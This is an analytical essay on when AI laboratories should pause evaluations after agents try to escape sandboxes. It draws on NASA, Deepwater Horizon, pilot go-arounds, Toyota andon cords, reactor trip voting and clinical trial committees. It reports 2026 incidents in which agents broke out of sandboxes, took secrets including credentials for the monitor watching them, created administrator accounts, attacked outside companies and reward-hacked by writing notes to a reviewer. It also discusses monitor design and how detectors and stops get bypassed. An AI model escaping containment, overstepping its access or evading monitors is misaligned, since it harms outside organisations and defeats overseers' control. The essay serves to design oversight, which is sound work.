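NASA did act on some anomalies. In the summer of 2002 it grounded the whole fleet for months after technicians found tiny cracks in the metal liners of fuel lines. On the first flight after that pause, in October, foam struck a booster, and NASA kept flying. The foam came from the same part of the tank as the foam that later doomed *Columbia*. The cracks were a new and obviously alarming fault, whereas foam strikes were familiar. That contrast is better evidence for normalization than either accident alone, although the comparison was still chosen with hindsight.

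The objection applies fully to Turner's cases, because every one of them ended in disaster. It also applies to Vaughan's study and the *Columbia* investigation. Both used documents written at the time, which guards against distorted memory but does not change how the cases were selected. The objection applies as well to OpenAI's timeline and AISI's admission, which were both written after the damage. The 2024 complaints about OpenAI predate its incident, but they are not about sandboxes.

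The objection doesn't apply to the 2008 and 2012 experiments. The researchers decided who would learn about a near miss and then compared people facing the same danger, so they didn't have to select cases by how they ended. The experiments are less realistic, though, because a participant who loses an imaginary rover suffers no real loss. The objection mostly doesn't apply to the airline study either, since it tracked carriers through good and bad years, whether or not an accident followed.

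The finding that survives is fairly narrow. After a lucky escape, people become more willing to take a risk whose size they already know, unless something makes the danger vivid. The experiments do not show that most ignored warnings lead to disaster, or how many blocked attempts would justify stopping an evaluation. They do give a laboratory a reason to decide before the first attempt how it will respond, when a run of good luck has not yet reassured anyone.

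Counting the uneventful cases can also strengthen a warning. The night before *Challenger*'s last launch, with below-freezing temperatures forecast for the morning, engineers from the company that made the boosters argued that the cold would stiffen the O-rings that sealed the joints. They compared temperatures only for flights with joint damage. Some of that damage had happened in warm weather, so the link to cold looked weak. In the full record, all four flights with joints colder than 65°F had damage, compared with 3 of the 19 warmer ones.

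## If anyone may stop the work, do they?

The engineers who argued against *Challenger*'s last launch had no power to stop it. Many industries now give everyone on site stop-work authority, which is the right, and often the duty, to halt a job that looks unsafe. An AI laboratory could adopt the same policy and let whoever first sees a failed breach attempt decide how to respond. But people who have this right often don't use it.

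### What the offshore rule requires

The US offshore drilling regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, added stop-work authority to its rules in April 2013, three years after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, in *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013). The current text is in *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, part of the US Code of Federal Regulations.

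Any worker, including a contractor's employee, may stop a job or refuse a task when there is an imminent danger. Under the rule, a danger is imminent if one could reasonably expect it to cause death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately, and the person in charge of the job must make sure the work stops in an orderly way. Companies must let workers use this right "without fear of reprisal", teach it to new staff and review it at safety meetings.

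Restarting is more restricted. Each facility must have one person with "ultimate work authority", and everyone there must know at all times who that is. Work resumes only when that person decides the danger has passed or never existed, and the decision must be recorded in writing. If several facilities work together on one operation, a single person holds this authority over all of them. A test that runs one company's model inside another company's environment could use the same arrangement, because otherwise each company may assume the other will step in. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

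The offshore threshold is quite high. A cleanly blocked breach attempt would seldom meet it, since the barrier held. Some company policies set a much lower threshold. Sample wording in IRMI's *Stop Work Authority and the Bystander Effect* requires employees to stop whenever they have "concerns or questions" about how well a risk is controlled. Almost any blocked attempt would meet that threshold, but so would much ordinary agent behaviour.

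### The test result that somebody explained away

Workers on the Deepwater Horizon already had the right to stop work in 2010, under the policy of Transocean, the rig's owner. On April 20 the crew was preparing to seal a new oil well in the Gulf of Mexico and leave it for later use. To check for leaks, they ran a negative pressure test, in which they lowered the pressure inside the well, closed it and watched the gauge. The pressure would have stayed at zero in a sound well, but it rose every time the crew released it and finally reached 1,400 pounds per square inch.

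Oil and gas were getting into the well, but somebody suggested a harmless explanation, a "bladder effect" in which heavy fluid higher up pressed on the drill pipe. The crew repeated the test through a different pipe, saw no flow and accepted the result, although the gauge on the drill pipe still showed 1,400 psi. Within about two hours the well blew out, and the explosions killed 11 people. In *Deep Water* (2011), the presidential commission on the disaster reported that industry experts dismissed the theory.

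Fear may have played some part. The commission cited a survey from the month before in which 46 percent of participating crew members thought some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. But the survey doesn't show that anyone recognised the danger on April 20 and kept quiet. The people running the test seem to have persuaded themselves that there was no danger, so they would have seen no reason to use their right to stop.

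They also had no agreed standard for judging the test. The commission found that neither BP, which was drilling the well, nor Transocean had internal procedures for interpreting it. OpenAI's on-call staff may have been in a similar position when they let the June 27 run continue. If a laboratory hasn't defined a bad result in writing, staff will usually continue the work once someone offers a plausible explanation.

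### Pilots have a clear rule and rarely follow it

Airline pilots do have a written standard for when to abandon a landing. By a set height above the runway, the aircraft must be on the right path, at the right speed and descending at a reasonable rate. If it isn't, the approach is unstable, and airline policy generally requires the pilots to climb away and try again, which is called a go-around.

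Roughly 4 percent of landing approaches are unstable, and pilots should respond by abandoning the landing, or "going around." *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report to the Flight Safety Foundation, found that they do so only about 3 percent of the time. In 100,000 approaches, that is about 120 go-arounds for about 4,000 unstable approaches. The report estimates that a decision to go around could prevent about half of all accidents.

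To find out why pilots continue, researchers surveyed 2,340 of them. Some had recently experienced both a go-around and a landing from an unstable approach, and the researchers randomly assigned these pilots to describe one or the other. This was meant to ensure that any difference came from the situation and not from the kind of person flying.

| Pilots' answers | Described a go-around | Described an unstable landing |
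|---|---|---|
| Descending faster than 1,000 feet a minute | 47% | 47% |
| Saw the instability as risky or unmanageable (scale to 6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Company pressure to land influenced the decision (scale to 4) | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| Pressure from peers influenced the decision (scale to 4) | 1.55 | 1.81 |
| Their company reprimands pilots for going around | 7% | 4% |
| Thought afterwards that they had decided wrongly (scale to 6) | 1.43 | 4.15 |

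Very few pilots expected punishment for going around, and hardly any felt pressure from the company to land. During the approach, the pilots who continued differed most from those who went around in how risky the situation seemed to them, and many who continued later regretted it. A promise of no reprisals therefore removes only one obstacle to stopping, which was a small one for these pilots.

Some of the difference in perceived risk was justified, because the pilots who went around were more likely to have met wind shear, poor visibility or a slippery runway. The survey also relied on memory, sometimes of events three years old. The two groups in the table made up 16 and 36 percent of the sample, so either the researchers split the pilots unevenly or more pilots dropped out of one group. Uneven dropout would weaken the random assignment.

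Pilots also did not consider the rule's criteria realistic. Blajev and Curtis partly agreed, concluding that existing guidance may encourage go-arounds when the risk is very low. Crews reported that one go-around in ten itself had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits.

Pilots' record is the most worrying precedent for a rule that every blocked attempt must stop an evaluation. Their standard for abandoning a landing is specific and their own lives are at risk, yet they overrule it about 97 percent of the time, largely because the landing usually turns out fine. On-call engineers who had seen hundreds of harmless blocked attempts would probably do the same. But low compliance isn't inevitable. A couple of airlines told the researchers that their crews abandon the landing in nearly 100 percent of the cases where policy requires it, though the report doesn't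 explain how they achieved this.

### Stopping as a way to finish the job

Research in other workplaces also suggests that courage is only part of the problem. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) held ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry, asking what helped them to stop an unsafe task and what got in the way. They concluded that stopping depends on procedures, technical conditions and relations with other people as well as a worker's willingness, and that a formal authority to stop needs support from the rest of the workplace.

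A follow-up study, *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (2021), found that crews could stop easily when they treated the decision as a choice about the best way to complete the job, and that they didn't think of such choices as safety decisions. Procedures sometimes made them consider stopping but rarely led them to do it. They reasoned, sensibly, that if they cancelled a job because they couldn't follow a procedure, another crew would pick it up and run into the same difficulty, so nobody would be safer.

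An engineer watching an evaluation could reason the same way. If the engineer can only continue or kill the run, and someone will launch the same test in the same sandbox on Monday, killing it achieves little. The study recommends giving workers other ways to complete the job, ones they can arrange themselves. In a laboratory, that might mean letting the engineer move the run to a better-isolated sandbox, or cut its network connection and continue with the parts of the task that don't need one.

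### Toyota's cord calls for help first

Toyota's assembly lines show what it looks like when people use a stopping system constantly. A cord runs along the line, and a worker who notices a problem pulls it. Popular accounts have it that this brings the entire factory to a halt. Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026), which draws on a handbook by Jeffrey Liker and David Meier, describes a milder sequence:

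1. The pull sounds an alarm and turns on a yellow light on a signal board called an andon. The line keeps moving.
2. A team leader hurries to the spot. The leader and the worker have perhaps 5 to 30 seconds before the line reaches a fixed position, the end of one work cycle.
3. If they solve the problem in time, the leader pulls the cord again, the light goes back to green and the line never stops. This is how most calls end.
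4. If they don't, the line stops at the fixed position. Only one segment stops, and small stocks of partly built cars keep the next segment supplied for up to about ten minutes.

Several features make this easy. The worker only has to notice that something is off, not prove that it is dangerous or decide alone whether to stop. The line then halts by default unless somebody fixes the problem. It stops between tasks, so nobody has to leave a job half done, which could cause further defects.

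The expensive part of an andon cord is employing team leaders who have time to answer it. According to Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* (2026), team leaders are not supposed to spend every second making parts, and when no one is calling, they study the causes of earlier calls. Liker and Meier advise against installing cords before this support exists, because an unstable process would produce more calls than anyone could answer. Lean Blog's author has seen a hospital send its "stop the line" calls to an email inbox, or to a phone that sometimes went to voicemail.

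In 2007 the BBC compared two American plants with similar cords, according to Lean Blog. Workers pulled them about 2,000 times a week at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, and twice a week at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan. The BBC blamed generations of mistrust between workers and managers. Liker added that Ford had created team leaders to answer the calls, but its finance department then said it would compare the plant with one that had no team leaders, and the role might be cut if it did not prove its value.

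This is only one comparison, and we can't tell from the number of pulls how many were useful. Still, Ford is unlikely to have had a thousand times fewer problems. A laboratory whose staff almost never stop a run should likewise be slow to take that as evidence that its runs are safe.

### What an on-call engineer would need

Acknowledging an alert quickly isn't enough if the person who does so can't stop the work. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training, which was not supposed to have internet access, began sending questions to a public chatbot. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the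 alert, five times the 30 minutes that OpenAI's rule allows for severe alerts.

It isn't clear what happened in those hours. The staff member may have assumed that the machine had already stopped the run, or may have lacked the tools or authority to stop it. OpenAI eventually halted far more than that run, pausing the training of its most advanced models for the second time in less than three months (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). Ending the run sooner might not have prevented the pause, because the agent had already exposed a gap in the network controls.

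To make stopping routine, a laboratory would have to change what happens when an engineer gets an alert. The signal will often be ambiguous, so the engineer should be able to stop the evaluation because they can't explain the signal, without first establishing that it is dangerous. Someone else then has to come and help, preferably someone who understands both agent behaviour and networks. An engineer working alone at a weekend with a puzzling log is in a position more like the Dearborn worker's than the Georgetown worker's.

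The engineer's decision to stop also delays other people's work. At Toyota, the spare stock between segments absorbs a short stop. Evaluation schedules could likewise include spare days, so that a pause doesn't immediately threaten a release date. Managers would also have to avoid Ford's mistake of judging the team that responds to alarms by how much it slows work.

Staff could make a stop much easier to undo by saving the state of the agent and its sandbox at regular intervals. An engineer who can freeze a run and resume it 20 minutes later risks very little by stopping it. If the only way to stop a run destroys three days of work, the decision is more like the pilot's, where both options have drawbacks and carrying on usually works out. Some runs will not resume cleanly, for example if the task has a time limit or depends on a live outside service, and engineers will be most reluctant to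 stop those.

Toyota can safely keep the line moving while the team leader looks at a problem, because a badly fitted door does no further harm in 30 seconds. An AI agent can do a lot in that time, so if it may already have got past a barrier, it is better to freeze the run before calling for help.

The engineer's personal stake is harder to change. An engineer who stops a run has to explain why, but one who lets it continue usually doesn't. For airlines, Blajev and Curtis recommend that managers instead follow up, without punishment, every approach that continues to an unstable landing. A laboratory could ask for a short written reason each time someone sees an alert and lets the run continue. Such a record from June 27 would at least have shown what OpenAI's staff knew.

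Pilots also seem to benefit when someone else suggests stopping. In the survey, 56 percent of those who described a go-around remembered someone prompting the crew to do it, compared with 13 percent of those who landed. The prompts may not have caused all of that difference, since people speak up more when things look worse. But Blajev and Curtis think that automated alerts, which don't depend on a colleague speaking up, could be the most effective way to improve these decisions. An evaluation monitor could similarly recommend a pause, instead of only describing unusual network traffic and leaving the engineer to think of pausing.

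## When should a machine stop the test without asking anyone?

A monitor that recommends a pause still depends on a person to act, and some dangers develop faster than a person can respond. Nuclear reactors and chemical plants have equipment that shuts them down automatically for this reason. Medical researchers usually face slower dangers, so they set limits in advance but leave the decision to stop to a committee. An AI laboratory could use elements of both approaches.

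### How a reactor shuts itself down

NRC's *Reactor Protection System* (2008), a training manual for one American reactor design, explains the sequence. For high pressure in the cooling system, it works like this:

1. Four separate sensors measure the pressure.
2. Each sensor's electronics compare the reading with two preset values. At 2,350 pounds per square inch, an early alarm goes off. At 2,400, the set point, that channel signals for a shutdown, or trip.
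3. If at least two of the four channels signal a trip for the same measurement, the system cuts power to the magnetic devices that hold up the control rods.
4. The rods drop into the core and stop the nuclear reaction.

The rods also drop if the protection system loses all power, so the reactor shuts down rather than running unprotected. A laboratory could copy this by letting each sandbox run only while it receives a regular signal from the monitor. If the monitor crashed or an agent disabled it, the run would freeze.

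The set point for an automatic stop has to leave some margin before the safety limit. eCFR's *Technical specifications*, a section of US nuclear law, requires settings at which automatic action will correct a problem before the reactor exceeds a safety limit. If the limit for a sandbox is contact with outside systems, the machine should stop the test earlier, such as when the model gets past an inner barrier. The comparison isn't perfect, because reactor pressure has to rise through lower values before it reaches a limit, whereas an agent may go from ordinary work to the open internet with one command.

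### Missed trips and spurious trips

Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* points out that a shutdown system can fail to act when it should, or act when it doesn't need to. Engineers call an unneeded shutdown a spurious trip.

The NRC manual builds up its design one sensor at a time. With only one sensor, the reactor may not trip when it should if that sensor fails. With two, either of which can trip the reactor, one still works if the other fails, but a false reading from either shuts down a healthy reactor. With three, two of which must agree, no single fault can block a needed trip or cause an unneeded one. A fourth lets engineers take one out for testing and still have three working. Engineers call such rules voting.

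To see what voting might do for an AI test, suppose that each detector misses 10 percent of serious breaches and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless runs, and that their errors are independent. (These figures are invented.)

| Detectors | Alarms needed to stop | Serious breaches missed | False stops per 10,000 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 1% | 199 |
| 2 | 2 | 19% | 1 |
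| 3 | 2 | 2.8% | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.4% | 6 |

Two out of three beats a single detector on both counts, which helps to explain why engineers like it.

Chemical plants use the same arrangements. Sensors feed a logic unit, which operates a final device such as a shutoff valve. Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) uses as its baseline a single device that fails to act about once in 30 times it is needed. According to Instrumentation Tools' *1oo2 Voting Architecture*, adding a second device that can trip (shut down) the plant by itself cuts missed trips more than tenfold but doubles spurious ones. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) notes that an international standard requires designers to specify a spurious trip rate, but that safety engineers are often preoccupied with missed trips. A laboratory should set targets for both missed and spurious stops before it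 switches on an automatic stop.

Voting helps much less when detectors share a weakness. The matching breakers at Salem jammed at the same time, and three copies of one AI classifier would probably miss the same attack. Instrumentation Tools' *Trips and Interlocks* recommends using different types of components to protect against failures with a common cause. An AI test could combine a network sensor, a sensor on the host machine and a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning.

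However, some alarms should be enough to stop a run on their own. Under a two-out-of-three rule, a run could continue after its agent got online from an offline sandbox, if the host sensor registered nothing and the agent's reasoning sounded innocent. The rule is better suited to ambiguous signals, such as unusual probing.

### When a committee decides

In many large clinical trials, a committee of experts reviews the results as they come in. *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, recommends that the committee and the trial's sponsor agree beforehand how to decide whether to stop early. The plan usually includes a statistical boundary, which sets how large the benefit must be at each review to justify ending the trial. When results cross the boundary, the committee usually recommends stopping, but "it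 is not obligated to do so". A new safety concern, for example, might make the benefit less convincing. The FDA issued a draft replacement for this guidance in February 2024 (Ravitz, Geetter and colleagues, *FDA Proposes Rule to Update Clinical Trial Data Monitoring*).

The boundary has to allow for repeated looks at the data, since each look is another chance to mistake luck for a real effect. A monitor that checks every action of an AI agent has the same problem. If it wrongly flags one harmless action in 10,000, it will flag about half of all harmless runs that last 7,000 actions.

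The FDA generally accepts weaker proof from a committee that wants to stop a trial for harm than from one that wants to stop it for benefit. OpenAI's default pause similarly favors caution, because nobody has to prove that the alarm is real.

Committees suit trials in which harm takes weeks or months to appear and a mistaken stop could delay a useful treatment. They can also recommend a milder step than stopping, such as a lower dose. For trials likely to finish quickly, the FDA suggests planning pauses so that the committee can review the data before the next group of patients joins. A laboratory could likewise start with 50 agents and have people review their behaviour before launching the next thousand. This would have suited OpenAI's July tests, where agents began looking for ways out within hours.

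### What a stop has to be worth

Suppose an alarm goes off during an evaluation. Let *p* be the probability that serious harm follows if the test continues, *L* the cost of that harm and *S* the cost of stopping. Continuing has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Stopping costs *S*, assuming that it prevents the harm. The testers should therefore stop when

*p* × *L* > *S*, or equivalently *p* > *S* / *L*.

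If, for example, a pause costs $200,000 and a breach costs $50 million, the testers should stop when the probability of a breach is above 0.4 percent (200,000 / 50,000,000). At 1 percent, continuing has an expected cost of $500,000, so they should stop. At 0.1 percent, the expected cost is $50,000, so they should continue.

Stopping can therefore be justified even when nearly every alarm is false. If one run in 10,000 would lead to a serious breach, the single detector in the table would flag 90 of the 100 dangerous runs in a million, along with about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about 0.9 percent of its alarms would be real, but that is still above the threshold for pausing. The laboratory would be right to pause, but it would do so about once every 100 runs and would surely look for a cheaper kind of stop. If freezing one run costs $500, the threshold for freezing it is only 1 in 100,000.

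Testers should respond differently to the same blocked attempt in the two imaginary sandboxes from earlier. In the neglected one, an attempt gets out one time in ten, so they should stop at once. In the well-kept one, the risk from one more attempt is one in 10,000, well below the 0.4 percent threshold. But if the testers expect more than about 40 further attempts, the combined risk passes the threshold there too, and an evaluation with thousands of runs could easily produce that many.

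A laboratory may count only its own losses in *L*, although a breach would also cost outsiders money. If outsiders would lose another $150 million, the threshold falls to 0.1 percent. A laboratory that ignores those losses will continue some tests that it should stop.

Testers also rarely know *p*. Suppose they are 96 percent sure that their sandbox is the well-kept one, with a 4 percent chance that it is the neglected one. Their estimate for a single further attempt is then 0.04 × 10% + 0.96 × 0.01%, or about 0.41 percent. That is just enough to justify the pause, and nearly all of it comes from the 4 percent chance that the sandbox is neglected. Anthropic's testers believed that their agents were offline, but they had much more reason to doubt this than they realised.

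Finally, a pause gives people time to investigate. Suppose a short freeze and inspection costs $5,000 and reliably shows whether the testers have the neglected sandbox or the well-kept one. They then pay for the full pause only if the sandbox is the neglected one. The expected cost is about $18,000, compared with roughly $200,000 for either stopping or continuing without inspecting. The best response to an unclear alarm may therefore be a brief, cheap freeze, even when a full halt is barely worthwhile.

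### Five hours and 34 minutes

The alert that eventually led OpenAI to its own agents went off at 12:03 UTC on July 19, 2026, which was 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where the company is based. OpenAI published a log of what happened before its responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs.

| Time (UTC) | Time since alert | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | 0 | A monitoring tool detected unusual account activity |
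| 14:43 | 2 h 40 min | Agents had gained access to 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors |
| 15:59 | 3 h 56 min | Agents took control of a host machine |
| 16:48 | 4 h 45 min | An agent created an administrator account |
| 17:00 | 4 h 57 min | Agents controlled connection points that other agents were using in the evaluation |
| 17:34 | 5 h 31 min | An agent solved its assigned task |
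| 17:37 | 5 h 34 min | Responders began stopping the runs |

The delay made the responders' job harder, because agents were gaining ways to return and credentials for the monitoring tool that had detected them. OpenAI's log does not record agents using those credentials to keep the tool from detecting them. Stopping the runs also didn't undo what the agents had done. The new administrator account existed until 00:55 the next day, more than eight hours after an agent created it.

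Judging by the log, people may also have had time to act. The first gain listed after the alert came 2 hours and 40 minutes later. Under OpenAI's current rule, people should have paused the work within an hour, before any of the gains in the table.

An automatic stop would also have had to identify which runs to stop. The alert concerned accounts associated with Artifactory, and responders linked it to ExploitGym only later. Without that link, a machine could have either done nothing or frozen everything that used Artifactory, which would have been much more disruptive. A laboratory that wants automatic stops to affect only the runs involved therefore needs a reliable way to trace activity on shared services to individual runs.

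That hour-long process would have been too slow eight days earlier. At 04:38 UTC on July 11, agents first extracted secrets from one of Hugging Face's servers, and 26 minutes later the company's credentials were on the agents' message board. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, an average of almost five a minute.

### Which stops to automate

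Nuclear regulators also use a 30-minute rule, but for a different purpose. In *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says it expects safety systems to start automatically for any fault that develops in less than about 30 minutes. Operators then have half an hour in which the plant stays safe without their help. ONR reasons that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are under stress and facing many alarms. It acknowledges that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need.

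OpenAI gives its staff the same half hour to think, but the agents can keep working during that time. A laboratory that followed the nuclear sequence would freeze the suspicious run first, then give people 30 minutes to decide whether to resume it. If they found nothing wrong, the freeze would have delayed one run by half an hour.

ONR allows a design to rely on people sooner in some simple cases. A crane driver is already at the controls, can recognise the few things that might go wrong, and can respond to all of them by stopping the crane. A tester watching one agent live, with a freeze button, is in a similar position, unlike an engineer who has just been paged on a Sunday morning.

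Speed is one reason to use a machine, but how clear the signal is and how serious a mistake would be also matter. An internet connection from an offline sandbox is a good candidate for an automatic stop because it is fast and unmistakable, and the laboratory can freeze the run and resume it later. Similarly, the section of US law quoted earlier requires automatic protection for reactors but lets people take the protective action at plants that reprocess nuclear fuel.

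People are better placed than a machine to make the decision if evidence builds up over days or a stop would be expensive. No single alarm could have shown whether the habits OpenAI's model was learning in May justified a pause in training. Someone had to compare runs and decide whether more training would make the problem worse. People should also decide whether to withdraw a model or stop every evaluation in a company, unless an attack is moving so quickly that waiting for them would be riskier than stopping by mistake.

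Many cases need both an automatic stop and a human decision. A machine can freeze one run within seconds and alert people, who can then decide whether to suspend the other runs. This is faster than waiting for a person and less disruptive than halting the whole evaluation at every alarm. Its main weakness is that other agents may continue the same attack while people deliberate, so the laboratory could also have the machine cut off any shared service involved.

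### Keeping people from switching it off

If an automatic stop keeps interrupting good work, people will look for a way around it. They may raise the threshold, mute the detector or move their tests to a sandbox without one. Bypassing the stop can be reasonable when an alarm is faulty, but a laboratory that makes it too easy may have no protection when a real breach occurs.

The ONR guidance lets reactor operators start a safety system early, but not disable one that is working correctly while the danger signal continues. The operators at Three Mile Island did roughly what this rule is meant to prevent when they cut back the emergency cooling water, although they thought they were protecting the plant.

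Reactor designers do allow some bypasses. On the reactor in the NRC manual, staff can use a key to disable one of the four channels for a particular trip, and the other three keep working. The plant makes only one key available for each type of trip, so nobody can disable two of its channels at once. Another bypass applies under conditions known to make a certain reading unreliable, and it ends automatically when those conditions change.

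If a detector produces too many false alarms, a laboratory could let staff mute it for a limited time and for one evaluation, with a written reason, while the other detectors stayed on. If they needed to mute a second one, the evaluation would have to wait. Engineers would then have a legitimate way to deal with a bad alarm, and less reason to remove the whole detection system.

The reactor's power limit shows how operators can safely adjust a set point. As they bring the reactor up to full power, an early alarm sounds when they near the current limit, and they press a button to raise it. They do this repeatedly, much as NASA kept accepting more damage to its O-rings, but the button cannot raise the limit above 106.5 percent of full power. A laboratory might let staff tolerate more probing in a hacking test but have some events, such as an agent taking over the host machine, trigger an automatic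 stop that no one on shift can remove.

Even a trusted automatic stop can fail. In a risk study of the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant in Maryland, accidents in which the reactor failed to shut down made up a third of the estimated core-melt risk. US rules later required plants of this type to have a second, independent shutdown system. Calvert Cliffs added one that trips at a slightly higher pressure and cuts the power at a different point. For an AI test, the backup could be a separate network cutoff that agents cannot reach, even if they control the machine running the sandbox.

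Staff at these reactors can test each stage, from the sensor to the circuit breakers, without shutting the reactor down. A laboratory could similarly have a dummy agent set off an alarm on purpose and check that the run stops. OpenAI's staff expected an automatic stop on September 20 that didn't happen, and a test like this might have exposed the fault before a real agent did.

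## Which behaviours should trigger which kind of pause?

When a barrier blocks a model's attempt to break out, testers could halt the whole evaluation every time, match the halt to the seriousness of the attempt, leave the decision to whoever is on duty, or keep testing and focus on strengthening the sandbox. There is a good case for each policy, and the laboratories' current rules include elements of all four.

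### Four policies

If any escape attempt halts the evaluation, engineers have no room to argue for continuing. Pilots overrule clear standards for abandoning a landing when the landing looks manageable, and engineers would probably find similar reasons to continue if the rule had exceptions. An attempt also reveals something about the model, and other runs use the same model. If a laboratory gives its agents solvable tasks and clear limits, attempts should become rare, and each halt would then be worth the disruption. But they may not become rare enough. Several Claude models often tried to leave the sandbox when Anthropic gave them programming tasks they could not finish inside it. Those tasks were meant to tempt the models, but an ordinary evaluation with some impossible tasks creates much the same temptation by accident.

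A graded policy saves the largest halts for the attempts that came closest to causing harm. Staff will tolerate frequent small stops more readily than frequent large ones, so they are less likely to switch a graded system off. OpenAI is developing graded triggers, which it plans to apply to behaviours including attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between runs and getting past other organisations' security controls.

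The severity of misbehaviour can be hard to grade. OpenAI replayed old sessions of its long-running model to test a new monitor, and reported that the monitor missed only low-severity misbehaviour. In one missed case, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared, logged in to its user's other machines, and tried but failed to get into other employees' machines. "Low severity" fairly describes the damage, but the model had tried to enter several people's machines without a good reason. A missing target also came before one of Anthropic's models broke into an outside company.

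Case-by-case judgement lets people react to things nobody thought to put on a list. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They took this as a sign of reward hacking, threw away three days of training and restarted from an earlier version. Probably nobody would have listed that trigger in advance. However, Anthropic also found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, which kept those tasks in use for longer. OpenAI's on-call staff also relied on judgement on June 27.

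People who would rather strengthen the sandbox can point out that stopping an evaluation doesn't fix the sandbox. If the barriers are strong enough, an escape attempt provides useful information about the model, which is the purpose of testing. Both companies have done a lot to strengthen their barriers. Anthropic moved its high-risk cyber tests to stronger sandboxes and has unreleased models attack the software that isolates them. In October, OpenAI said it would stop giving frontier models internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

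But after OpenAI repaired its sandbox in early July and resumed testing, agents got out through a different flaw. The company has since concluded that isolation alone cannot contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Verma argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what the models can do. If so, testers cannot monitor a model as reliably as a "keep watching" policy requires.

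These policies suit halts of different sizes, so they conflict less than they seem to. Freezing one run causes little enough disruption to do after any real attempt. Suspending an evaluation is more disruptive, so it makes sense to grade the evidence first. Withdrawing a model or pausing its training calls for human judgement. During any halt, engineers need to use the time to improve the sandbox.

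### Rules in force and rules still planned

The main rules adopted or announced since July 2026 are these:

| Who | What sets it off | What follows | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, internal cyber evaluations | Aggressive probing, an escape attempt or unexpected internet access | The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person | In force by August 31 |
| Anthropic's outside testers | A run goes beyond its stated scope | The monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise | Required since August for tests of unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards |
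| OpenAI | A likely violation of a critical security boundary | Staff pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | In force by August 18 |
| OpenAI | A frontier research model reaches the internet | The system alerts security staff and pauses the work | In force by November 18 |
| OpenAI | Paged staff do not answer | The system terminates the evaluation | In development in August |
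| OpenAI | Graded signs of misbehaviour | A set response for each grade | In development in August |
| AISI | An action outside the test's scope | A live monitor flags or blocks it | Planned in August, with live monitoring since introduced |

Of the automatic stops in force, only Anthropic's classifier expressly covers failed attempts, and it ends a single task. OpenAI's automatic pause begins after a model has reached the internet. OpenAI's 30-minute rule might cover a failed attempt if staff count a blocked attack as a "violation" of the boundary. The graded triggers should resolve this uncertainty, since OpenAI has said they will include attempts.

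Anthropic's rules for outside testers are also meant to prevent escape attempts. Testers must confirm that each task can be solved, state which targets and actions are allowed, and check before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed. They should phrase limits as instructions, such as telling the agent not to use the internet, instead of asserting that it has no connection, which was false in the three incidents Anthropic reported in July. If a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic works with the tester to find out whether they can reliably detect and halt runs that leave the permitted scope. Similarly, AISI's testers must now justify internet access each time instead of having it by default.

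A trigger works only on activity that is monitored. In August, OpenAI required its new monitoring for training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. By November, it covered all internal use of OpenAI's models with tools, according to an EconoTimes report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

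OpenAI has also become faster at stopping work once someone decides to. EconoTimes describes a system, Control Room, that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. If Control Room becomes unavailable, the output of frontier research models also stops. At the July attack's pace of almost five actions a minute, agents could take about three more actions in 35 seconds, but about 150 in the full 30 minutes staff have to decide.

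### Did OpenAI's safety framework already require a halt?

Large AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe the risks that would lead them to restrict a model. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with a High level of dangerous ability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the next level, Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

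Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

On July 21, in its first statement on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI promised to review the incident under this framework. Four days later, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) reported that several experts thought the models had already reached Critical. The framework committed OpenAI to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said a plain reading of the text supported the experts' view. But he saw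 room for dispute, because the flaws used against Hugging Face might not amount to "all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating.

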